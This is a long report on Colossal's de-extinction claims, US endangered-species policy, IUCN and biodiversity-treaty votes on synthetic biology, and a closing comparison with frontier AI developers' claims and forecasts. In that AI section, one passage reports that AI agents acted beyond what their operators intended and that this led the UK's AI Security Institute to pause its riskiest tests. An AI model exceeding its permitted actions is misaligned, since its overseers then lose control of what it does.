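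Colossal's advisers don't always share its views. Corey reported in 2021 that the geneticist Love Dalén had found no evidence that mammoths would slow the thawing of permafrost, and by 2025 Dalén was on the company's scientific board. But Colossal says that its boards guide its work and doesn't mention any power to veto a project. Recruiting so many experts also leaves fewer outsiders to judge the company. The Wildlife Society's *Are dire wolves back and what would that mean* sought a comment from a member of the society and disclosed that she was a Colossal adviser.

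### How the interior secretary used the announcement

Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, oversees the Fish and Wildlife Service, the agency that Sobkowicz would put in charge. On 7 April 2025, the day Colossal announced the wolves, he wrote that de-extinction could be a "bedrock" of species conservation. He complained that 97 per cent of species added to the endangered list remain on it, and blamed a preference for regulation over innovation. Two days later, according to Inside Climate News' *A Biotech Firm Says Its Genetic Tweaks of a Wolf Amount to 'De-Extinction'*, he told staff to "pick your favorite species and call up Colossal". He suggested bringing back the dodo and the kiwi, although the kiwi is not extinct.

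Burgum's figure is weak evidence of whether the Act works. A species can stay on the list for decades because it is still recovering, and the Act is credited with preventing the extinction of 99 per cent of listed species, according to Public Domain's *Trump's Interior Secretary Has Close Ties To The De-Extinction Company He Promotes*. A species can also leave the list because it has died out, which was the Service's reason for proposing to remove 23 species in 2021. Ronald Sandler told Inside Climate News that choosing between innovation and regulation was a "false dichotomy", because new technology helps nature only in combination with good policies and institutions.

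Burgum had known Colossal for two years. In March 2023, when Burgum was governor of North Dakota, Ben Lamm wrote to the state's commerce commissioner, Josh Teigen, about a project on an extinct giant bison. Teigen offered to help find partners and financing. Burgum joined a video call with Colossal's executives on 5 April, and in August the state's development fund took a $3 million equity stake in the company. Teigen later became an unpaid adviser to Colossal. In March 2025, weeks before the announcement, company representatives met Burgum in his new role to discuss how cloning could help conserve species.

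Colossal told Public Domain that the 2023 call was a routine introduction, that it had not asked for funds, and that Burgum's own investment companies had never invested in it. Nothing in the records contradicts this, and states often court new businesses. But North Dakota's purchase of equity gave its government a financial interest in Colossal's success while Burgum was governor, which was a good reason for him to leave the praise to someone else.

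### What was already planned

Most of the changes to the Endangered Species Act that followed had begun before the wolves appeared. In January 2025 President Trump ordered regular meetings of the "God Squad", a committee that can exempt projects from the Act, according to High Country News' *De-extinction isn't real but the conservation questions it raises are*. In February the administration dismissed about 5 per cent of the Fish and Wildlife Service's staff.

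About ten days after the announcement, the government proposed to narrow what counts as "harm" to a listed species, which the Act forbids. It wanted to rescind a long-standing regulatory definition that included destroying a species' habitat if that kills or injures animals. *The 'return' of an extinct wolf is not the answer* (2025) covered the proposal together with the dire wolf news, but the news may not have prompted it. The government's stated reason was that the definition did not match the best reading of the Act, and ten days would have been very little time to write such a rule from scratch.

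The Department of the Interior's *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform* (2026) presents the changes that the department completed in July 2026 as a return to the policy of Trump's first term, which ended before Colossal existed. Threatened species no longer receive the same protection as endangered ones by default. Officials must weigh economic and security effects when they designate critical habitat, and may exclude an area if doing so will not cause the species to go extinct. Burgum repeated his 97 per cent figure in the release but did not mention de-extinction.

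The announcement therefore probably did not cause these changes, but it gave Burgum a more attractive way to defend them. A minister who weakens habitat protection usually has to explain why losing a few species is acceptable, but Burgum could suggest that the losses might be temporary. Colossal helped him by putting his endorsement, including the line about a bedrock for conservation, on its dire wolf page, even though Beth Shapiro told Inside Climate News that de-extinction was no "silver bullet" and no replacement for traditional conservation.

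The biobank agreement of June 2026 is more closely connected to the company's work. Colossal's foundation promised to help collect and preserve genetic material, including frozen tissue and reproductive cells, from more than 2,300 threatened and endangered species. Interior had already mentioned biobanking in April 2025, when Inside Climate News asked about the dire wolf. The wolves may have helped Colossal win the agreement, but the company had already discussed conservation with Burgum in March, before the publicity.

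The plan has merit because cloning needs intact cells, and the foundation has promised to publish the genetic data for free. But Phelan reported that Colossal has not explained whether or how it might make money from the frozen cells. The Service would also need to know who keeps the samples if the company fails. These questions are urgent because the Service may one day have to rule on a Colossal permit while relying on the company to store samples.

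### Whether the promise weakens conservation

The premise of the moral-hazard argument is that people protect species partly because extinction is permanent. If extinction seems reversible, the argument goes, they will be less willing to pay for reserves or accept limits on building and hunting. More species will then die out, and scientists will not be able to make proxies of most of them. Boer-Cueva, Hochuli and colleagues, in *'De-extinction' of dire wolves promotes false hope*, add that stories of lost animals such as the passenger pigeon help campaigners argue for living ones, but lose their force if extinction seems temporary.

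NASW's *De-extinction narratives can change attitudes on conservation* describes a review of 52 web articles about de-extinction, most of which used words such as "revive" and "resurrect" that suggest extinction is reversible. The review covered only the articles, so it could not show whether they changed readers' minds.

*De-extinction and the risk of moral hazard* describes an experiment that tested this directly. The researchers gave members of the public scenarios in which an action was likely to cause an extinction and de-extinction was promised as a remedy, then measured their support for conservation. In an article republished by Nspirement, they reported no evidence that the promise made people more willing to accept extinction.

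This is the best evidence available on public opinion, and it counts against the simple version of the argument. It doesn't rule out a small effect, or one that builds slowly over years of headlines. People may also answer differently when the choice means giving up something, such as a new road or a job.

Research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, suggests that the effect might also be concentrated in certain groups. In *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument*, Corner and Pidgeon (2014) showed each person in a representative sample of the British public an argument either that geoengineering creates a moral hazard or that it doesn't. Overall, people found the moral hazard argument more convincing. Those who were sceptical about climate change or valued their own status and success were more likely to agree that geoengineering would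 make them less motivated to act. If de-extinction works the same way, a public-wide average could hide its effect on people who already dislike conservation rules.

The opposite effect, which Taylor Dotson predicts, is also possible. Turner and colleagues cite a 2023 Australian survey in which nearly 70 per cent of respondents supported reviving and reintroducing the thylacine. But those respondents would not necessarily accept limits on logging to provide it with habitat.

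The experiment did not cover officials, and Burgum's speech is the clearest case of one using the argument's logic. He was sceptical of the Act before he heard of the dire wolves, so they did not change his mind. His case shows the risk that a public promise of de-extinction can be useful to a politician even if voters don't believe it, because it makes a policy that may lead to the loss of species sound like progress.

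### The red wolf and the ferret

Colossal's best reply is that its tools already help living species. Besides cloning the four red wolves, it says it is applying its methods to the pink pigeon, the northern white rhino and the northern quoll, a small Australian marsupial. The three Louisiana canids that supplied blood for the clones could stay in the wild while their genes became available to breeders. Colossal says the clones could increase the number of founding lineages in the captive population by 25 per cent.

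Joseph Hinton, a wolf biologist who supervised fieldwork in the area and caught 44 of the animals, says they were simply coyotes. Other researchers see a large share of red wolf ancestry in them but cannot say for certain which genes came from which species. Benjamin Sacks, an expert on red wolf genetics, asked in Scientific American's *The Dire Wolf Hoopla Hides the Real Story* why anyone should take the unknown risks of cloning when breeders could mate the Louisiana animals with captive red wolves. Colossal could answer that cloning leaves the donors where they are. That answer would be stronger if wildlife agencies had agreed to breed from the clones. In April 2025, Shapiro said the company was still looking for a way to make that possible.

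People are the main danger to red wolves, and more genetic diversity would not change that. A federal programme built the population up to more than 120 and released animals in North Carolina, but drivers ran over some and hunters shot others after mistaking them for coyotes. The programme lapsed during Trump's first term, and only seven wolves were left in the wild. About 200 live in captivity, according to Hinton, so there is no shortage of animals to release. The wolves need land where people will not kill them, and the Endangered Species Act is the main federal law that can provide it.

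The black-footed ferret is a stronger example of what cloning can do. The clone born in 2020 had about three times the genetic diversity of most living ferrets, because she came from the frozen cells of an animal whose genes the modern population had lost. In 2024 another clone from the same cells gave birth to healthy young. Revive & Restore did this with the Fish and Wildlife Service, under a permit and as part of a decades-old recovery programme that mattered as much to its success as the cloning did. In April 2025, while Burgum was telling staff to call Colossal, Inside Climate News noted reports that job cuts and funding freezes could hold the ferret programme back.

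## Irreversible releases and the moratorium votes, 2025 to 2026

No regulator has yet had to decide whether a de-extinct animal may live in the wild, because Colossal keeps its wolves behind a fence and has not made a mammoth. In October 2025, however, IUCN members voted on a proposed moratorium on all releases of genetically engineered wild organisms that can reproduce. Its drafters cited irreversibility as one of their main reasons. Economists showed in the 1970s that whether irreversibility justifies waiting depends on what people would learn in the meantime and how hard it would be to reverse a mistake.

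### What makes a release hard to reverse

A released population can grow, whereas most pollution thins out over time. If 20 animals double in number every year, there will be 640 after five years and more than 20,000 after ten. Elephant populations grow by at most about 7 per cent a year, so 20 elephants would become 28 after five years and about 40 after ten. A wildlife agency that took five years to notice a problem and agree on a response could still recapture the elephants.

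Animals also move. Australian scientists released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles that damaged sugar cane. The toads now live across much of northern Australia, and nobody has found a way to remove them.

Interbreeding can be even harder to reverse, because the released animals' genes stay in the wild population after the animals are gone. The ruddy duck, a North American species that escaped from collections in Britain, reached Spain and bred with the endangered white-headed duck, so the Spanish authorities had to shoot hybrids as well as ruddy ducks. After many generations of interbreeding, the Louisiana canids carry a mix of red wolf and coyote genes. If fertile edited wolves escaped and bred with grey wolves, a genetic test could identify the animals that carried the edits, but someone would have to catch every wolf to test it.

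Some harms also appear late. A parasite may take years to reach a vulnerable species, and vegetation may take decades to change. By then the animals may have multiplied and spread so far that the exit strategy in the IUCN's 2016 principles no longer works.

Some of these effects are irreversible in principle. If a released predator kills the last members of a living species, no amount of money can bring the species back, because cloning or editing would produce only a proxy. Other effects can be reversed if someone pays for it. Rats had lived on the sub-Antarctic island of South Georgia for about two centuries when a charity spread poison bait from helicopters. It declared the island free of rats in 2018. That method suited a remote island with no native land mammals. In a settled region on a continent, the bait would kill other animals, residents would object and new rats would arrive from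 neighbouring areas, so a government might reasonably decide to tolerate the rats.

People often call an effect "irreversible" both when it can't be reversed in principle and when reversing it would cost too much, but the two claims need different evidence. For the first, a critic has to name what would be lost for good, while for the second, the critic has to estimate what removal would cost and identify who would pay. The estimated cost can rise as a population grows or fall as methods improve.

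### Why irreversibility favours waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered a natural area that a government could either preserve or develop. The government could not restore the land after developing it, but it could preserve the land and develop it later, when people knew more about its value. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a government indifferent to risk will develop too readily if it only adds up expected benefits and costs, because it ignores the value of being able to act on what it learns. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) and called it the "irreversibility effect".

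Suppose a release has a 0.6 probability of going well, which is worth +10, and a 0.4 probability of going badly, which is worth −10. The expected value of releasing now is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so someone who does not consider waiting would go ahead.

Now suppose that a few years of research would reveal whether the release is a good one, and that the delay would reduce the gain from a good release by 1. The decision-maker would then release only in the good case, for a gain of 9. The expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. This is 3.4 more than the expected value of releasing immediately, because waiting avoids an expected loss of 4 and gives up an expected gain of 0.6.

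The result changes if people can undo a bad release with a total loss of 1, including any damage the animals do before their removal. Releasing now is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, slightly more than waiting. There is little point in years of research if a trial release would answer the question and a mistake could be corrected with little loss.

| Assumption | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting |
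|---|---|---|
| A bad release is permanent | 2 | 5.4 |
| People can undo a bad release for 1 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| A bad release is permanent and people learn nothing by waiting | 2 | 1.4 |
| A bad release is permanent and waiting forfeits the whole benefit | 2 | 0 |

These numbers are illustrative, so it matters how far they can change before the conclusion changes. The most important assumption is that people learn something by waiting. If they don't, they face the same odds later and have lost time, so a late release is worth only 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 10 = 1.4. In this example, waiting is better as long as the research has more than a 15 per cent chance of giving a clear answer. A pause is therefore much easier to defend if someone funds experiments during it. Even then, a release may be the only way to learn some facts, such as how far a herd of edited elephants would roam.

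The choice also depends on how reliably people could remove the animals. If the loss is 1 when removal works and the full 10 when it fails, removal would have to work about 94 per cent of the time for releasing now to be better than waiting. Few wildlife managers could promise that for an animal that hides well or breeds quickly.

In the basic example, waiting would still be the better choice even if the delay lost two-thirds of the benefit. It would be the worse choice if the delay lost nearly all of the benefit, as it might for a living species that will soon die out without help. Extinction is irreversible too, so the same reasoning can favour acting early. Mammoths, by contrast, have been gone for thousands of years, and waiting a few more would sacrifice little unless edited elephants could do as much for the permafrost as their supporters hope.

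The calculation also combines everyone's gains and losses, but a company may count only its own. A company that keeps the whole benefit of a good release but pays for only a tenth of the damage from a bad one would value releasing now at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, the same as for a release that people can undo with little loss. The company would release now, although waiting would be better overall. This is ordinary moral hazard, and a regulator could correct it by making the company liable for the damage or requiring it to set money aside beforehand.

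### The two motions in Abu Dhabi

The IUCN's more than 1,500 members meet every four years to set its policy. At the 2025 congress in Abu Dhabi, they considered two motions on synthetic biology. Synthetic biology covers a wide range of methods for designing and altering genetic material and living things, including the gene editing that Colossal uses. Motion 87 proposed a general policy, and Motion 133 proposed a moratorium on releases. A working group discussed reconciling the two but decided to keep them separate, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 IUCN World Conservation Congress* (2025).

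IUCN members had asked for the policy at their previous congress, in Marseille in 2021, and the IUCN's governing council sponsored the motion. Representatives of 15 member organisations took a training course, deliberated for a week and produced 80 recommendations (IUCN, 2025). A working group then drafted the policy, which went through two rounds of review and drew more than 800 comments. The German environment ministry and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation paid for the process, and the organisers decided not to ask companies or campaign groups for money (IUCN, 2025).

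On 14 October members adopted the policy with about 88 per cent of the vote. IUCN said the policy should not be read as supporting or opposing synthetic biology. Under the policy, people are to decide case by case how, when and under what conditions to approve a use, taking a precautionary approach. The policy also covers uses in farming, industry and medicine that might affect nature. It includes the principle of free, prior and informed consent, and so goes further for Indigenous peoples than the 2016 principles on proxies did. The announcement does not mention de-extinction, but an edited elephant would fall within the policy's definition of synthetic biology.

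Motion 133 was much stricter. IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* called on members to consider only releases that did not involve modified wild organisms "capable of replication and transmission in natural ecosystems". That would have ruled out gene drives, genetic changes designed so that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit them instead of the usual half. A gene drive can spread through a population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. The moratorium would have lasted until a later congress voted to end it, which on the usual schedule meant 2029 at the earliest. Research in containment could have continued.

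The motion did not mention de-extinction either, but its wording would have covered some proxies, such as a herd of edited elephants breeding on the tundra. It would not have covered Colossal's present wolves, because the company keeps them in captivity, and it might not have covered an unedited clone such as the bucardo, since cloning alone may not count as genetic modification. The motion was addressed only to IUCN members, so it could not have bound Colossal, but a government could have cited it when refusing the company a permit.

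Members debated the motion on 15 October. Minderoo, an Australian philanthropic foundation, objected that the motion broke the IUCN's statutes because it contradicted a 2018 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Member groups from Germany, Benin, Canada and Switzerland disputed this. Minderoo's argument was weak because the 2018 decision set conditions that countries should meet before releasing organisms with gene drives, including a risk assessment for each case, but did not oblige anyone to release them. A conservation body can ask its members to be more cautious than a treaty requires. After a long discussion, the Wildlife Conservation Society called for a vote to end the debate, and members narrowly agreed.

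They then approved five amendments. The changes marked in the text softened its tone considerably:

- "Precautionary deferment" replaced "moratorium" in the title.
- A new paragraph recognised the potential benefits for conservation, public health and climate adaptation.
- Another linked conservation with goals such as food security and the eradication of poverty.
- A statement that genetic engineering of wild species was incompatible with the IUCN's values became an acknowledgement that members disagreed about this.
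- A passage ruling out releases during research gained a time limit, "until robust risk assessment frameworks are developed".

The changes kept the central call to hold back releases. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that members narrowly rejected the amended motion, and the margin was a single vote. The policy had won about 88 per cent support the day before, so many members must have voted for both motions. They evidently saw no contradiction between a general procedure for judging synthetic biology and a pause on the releases hardest to reverse.

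The vote also casts doubt on the IUCN's description of its own field. In its announcement, the IUCN said that most conservationists were undecided about the use of synthetic biology, with small proportions for and against. When members had to choose, they split almost evenly, although undecided members may have voted for either side.

### Deciding case by case

The main argument for deciding case by case is that releases differ too much for one rule. The preamble to Motion 133 states that engineering wild species in natural ecosystems "is irreversible". That is a fair description of a gene drive in a widespread insect, but much less accurate for a dozen elephants with tracking collars, which keepers could catch again. A general pause would treat the insect and the elephants alike because both can reproduce.

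A pause can also deprive a threatened species of its best chance. Maria Julia Oliva, who co-chaired the group that drafted the IUCN policy, said it gave "new hope" for species facing threats that nobody can yet manage. National Wildlife Federation's *Is Synthetic Biology Worth the Risk?* (2026) discusses one such species, the southern corroboree frog. A fungal skin disease has nearly wiped it out in the Australian mountains, and nobody knows how to clear the fungus from its habitat. Scientists might one day give the frog genes that let it survive infection. The edited frogs would help only if they bred in the wild, which would also make their release hard to reverse. Zoos keep the species alive in the meantime, which makes waiting less risky.

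One good reply from supporters of a pause is that small risks add up when regulators judge each release separately. If ten releases each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing permanent damage, the chance that at least one did would be about 40 per cent. A regulator who approved all ten might think each decision reasonable and never be asked about the total risk. The benefits add up too, so this does not show that the releases would be wrong, but someone should be responsible for assessing the releases together.

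They can also point out that case-by-case decisions are only as good as the methods for assessing each case. In August 2026, governments prepared a draft decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity with a passage noting that the convention's expert group saw a need for better ways to assess the effects of synthetic biology. Governments had not agreed on whether to keep that passage. If assessors cannot yet estimate the chance of serious harm, even a careful review of each project may reveal little about its risks.

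Motion 133 would have done only part of what was needed to make waiting worthwhile. Its drafters wanted contained research to continue openly, which could have improved the odds of a good decision. But the only study they requested was for the IUCN's environmental law commission to examine whether engineering wild species fits the organisation's principles. That study might have settled what members value, but it would not have estimated how often edited animals escape, spread or harm their wild relatives. The amendment about risk assessment frameworks came closer because it tied the delay to something people could learn, but the central paragraph left the end date to a vote.

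A better motion might have divided releases by how hard they would be to reverse. It could have paused gene drives and other changes that spread by themselves, while letting sterile or easily recaptured animals go through individual review. It could also have named the experiments that members wanted to see before the pause ended. Because the margin was one vote, a narrower motion might well have passed.

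The campaign group Beyond GM wrote in GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) that many saw the result as a betrayal of conservation's first principles, and it blamed biotech lobbyists. It also wrote that members rejected the moratorium and adopted the policy "instead", although they adopted the policy first and could have passed both. The refusal to take company money is evidence against the idea that industry bought the policy, but it doesn't show whether there was lobbying before the moratorium vote. Beyond GM's stronger point is that once an organisation has a procedure for approving something, approval becomes a normal possibility, even if the organisation claims to be neutral.

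Even if the moratorium had passed, it might have had little practical effect. In 2004, IUCN members passed a resolution calling for a moratorium on further releases of genetically modified organisms, and farmers have planted far more modified crops since then. An IUCN resolution matters mainly when governments follow it or write its ideas into law, so the talks among governments the year after the vote had more potential to change what countries do.

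### The decision in Yerevan

Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Yerevan, Armenia, in the second half of October 2026. They adopted nearly 50 decisions, including one on synthetic biology and one on assessing the risks of living modified organisms, according to the Convention's press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The press release gives no details of either decision. The draft that the parties' scientific advisory body sent from Nairobi on 1 August sets out the options on synthetic biology that governments brought to Yerevan.

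The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft, *Synthetic biology* (2026), contained no moratorium. Much of it was still in square brackets, which mark words that negotiators have not agreed on. Third World Network, a campaign group, attributed this partly to a lack of time. One bracketed paragraph would have either "reminded" or "urged" countries to take a precautionary approach to research, releases and other uses. Neither verb would oblige a country to refuse a release or set a standard that a developer must meet.

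Governments also disagreed about whether to set up a new group of experts. The group might have studied the use of synthetic biology in conservation, its combination with artificial intelligence, or methods for assessing its benefits and harms. Under the alternative wording, no new group was necessary "at the present time". The work on methods would have been the most useful option for anyone who wants to decide case by case, since regulators need those methods whatever they are asked to approve.

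A third dispute was over an action plan to help countries, especially poorer ones, build the expertise to use and assess synthetic biology. The plan describes its suggested actions as voluntary. Its guiding principles combine the precautionary wording of the Rio Declaration with a "case-by-case approach". They also include the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities, but only "in accordance with national priorities and circumstances", which gives governments considerable room to decide what consent means. The plan lists the new IUCN policy among the frameworks its users may consider, which is one way a non-binding policy can influence governments.

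The draft's firmest instruction was for the convention's staff to review all work on synthetic biology under the treaty since 2010 for gaps and duplication, if they had the money. Governments would consider the review before the nineteenth conference. The eighteenth is due in Ecuador in 2028, so on the usual two-year cycle the review would inform decisions in about 2030. In August 2026 Colossal delayed the expected birth of its first mammoth calf from 2028 to the early 2030s, but that still leaves little time to turn the review's results into rules before the company might want to test a mammoth outdoors.

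The draft noted the current and potential benefits that the expert group had listed, but added that these examples were "illustrative" and did not come from an assessment by the group. Third World Network had warned that commercial interests were still making unverified claims about benefits, and wanted a clear separation of "hype and hubris versus reality". The governments' wording partly supports this concern because it stops a company from citing the list as proof that an application works, but it does not show that the benefits are false.

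None of the draft decision's fourteen numbered paragraphs mentions de-extinction, although the proposed work on conservation uses and the general call for precaution could have included it. The omission is understandable, since nobody has asked to release a proxy and other applications of synthetic biology are much closer to being used in the field. But it leaves regulators without an agreed way to classify proxies, a gap the IUCN's experts pointed out in 2016.

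The treaty itself already requires its members, as far as possible and appropriate, to manage the risks of releasing modified organisms that are likely to harm biodiversity, and to prevent or control alien species that threaten ecosystems. Australia and Mauritius are members, so both duties would apply if Colossal tried to return the thylacine to Tasmania or the dodo to Mauritius. Neither would apply to a herd of edited elephants on Alaska's North Slope, because the United States has never ratified the treaty.

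## AI developers' claims compared with the evidence, 2015 to 2026

Like Colossal, frontier AI developers make claims about what their products can do, how safe they are and how they will benefit the world. The two fields differ in how soon outsiders can discover that a claim is false and in how many people are harmed if it is.

| | Commercial de-extinction | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Few so far | More than a billion users, and many others |
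| Money | One leading company, valued at $10.2 billion in 2025 | Two developers alone had revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 |
| Containment | A fence around five wolves | Software controls, which do not apply to open weights |
| Rivals | None of similar size | Several companies in the United States and China |
| Speed | Slow, because an elephant pregnancy takes 22 months | New models every few months |
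| Publicity | Almost entirely about benefits | Benefits, and warnings about the companies' own products |

Paying customers can test AI developers' claims by using their products, a check that de-extinction lacks. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives the $100 billion figure for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Their customers can try a rival's model the same afternoon and cancel if they are disappointed.

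AI is harder to contain. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, paused its riskiest tests after AI agents (models that use other software to carry out tasks) acted beyond what their operators intended. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the incident as one of several across the sector.

### Whether warnings are marketing

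Colossal has nothing to gain from warning that a mammoth could be dangerous, but AI developers often warn about their own products. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Sceptics regard such warnings as marketing, because saying that a product could end civilisation implies that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors. Fear can also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models.

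AI developers' commercial incentive to warn about the dangers of AI doesn't show that the warnings are false, and people with no model to sell also give them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several risk management practices.

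The charge also fits a company's warning that AI might one day end the world better than it fits a published test in which the company's own model misbehaved. The warning does the company little harm, but the test result gives customers a reason to go elsewhere and regulators something specific to ask about.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and concluded that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while almost everyone else had expected too little progress. By Todd's rule of thumb, what company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little.

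Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. Todd had expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. They reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such a result in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

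Todd had long argued that AI might advance quickly, and he chose which forecasts to score, so other records are a useful check. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress was about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. Even one of the most aggressive public forecasts therefore overstated the pace of progress by only about a third to a half.

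AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the least flattering record, with only one of five settled predictions marked correct. The misses include predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90 per cent of code, by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five predictions are too few to judge an industry, and the site deliberately picks the loudest ones. It also marks a prediction as missed whether it was a few months early or entirely wrong. Amodei's was early, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers.

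Colossal's delays are not much worse than those of AI developers. In 2021 it promised a mammoth in seven years, and it now expects the work to take ten to fourteen years from that date, or 50 to 70 per cent of the original pace. But AI developers had working products in the meantime, which outsiders could use to judge whether the next promise was plausible. A mammoth project has no comparable intermediate product, and Colossal has not yet announced a pregnancy.

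### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of progress on practical tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, the "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

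METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do a set of tasks and times them. It then gives each model several attempts at the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

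In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate of a horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from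 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are well past the 2-to-30-minute range, so this effect cannot explain their recent gains.

METR's own staff have found the measure hard to predict. Cotra (2026) guessed in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a new model had scored about 12 hours, up from five, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her guess was much too low. METR's figure in November was close to her original guess, though it came from a different set of tasks.

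A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean a model can do three days of an employee's work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, because they start without the background knowledge an experienced employee would have. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

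Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that charts of this kind mislead people because real work is much messier. His figures, based on OpenAI and Google data about how their staff use AI, imply a horizon at 80 per cent reliability of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. His extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best model of September 2026. When he compared the same models on both measures, the gap shrank to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

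The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, which explains part of the gap between it and OpenAI's 12 minutes. Todd thought the measured horizon at 80 per cent reliability was on track to reach about six hours by the end of 2026. That is still 30 times OpenAI's figure, and much of the remaining gap is plausibly due to the difference between benchmark tasks and real work. OpenAI also published the data that Naam used against the more dramatic forecasts, which a company interested only in hype would have withheld.

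The Remote Labor Index is closer to real work. It tests AI agents on projects that freelancers were paid to do, in fields such as design and data analysis, and people judge whether a client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, which still fell short on more than half the projects. Anthropic published this score for its own product, but the same table gives about 21 per cent for another of its models and for one of OpenAI's, roughly eight times the best score a year earlier.

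Claims about work inside a company are harder to check. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after Anthropic gave it unusual access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, citing the risk of helping competitors. METR was able to disclose the redactions and report which conclusions depended on them. Colossal has not given any outside body comparable access to its wolves and their DNA.

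### The Yang–Mills proof

Mathematical proofs allow the strictest check on a capability claim. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so nobody has to trust the company that produced it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced three discoveries on 26 October 2026, including a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem.

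OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise their review. Five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, took on the Yang–Mills manuscript. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained on 3 November that the group wanted to know whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones. A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises without showing that it is the one people care about.

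In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the company had constructed Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They accepted the result but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on.

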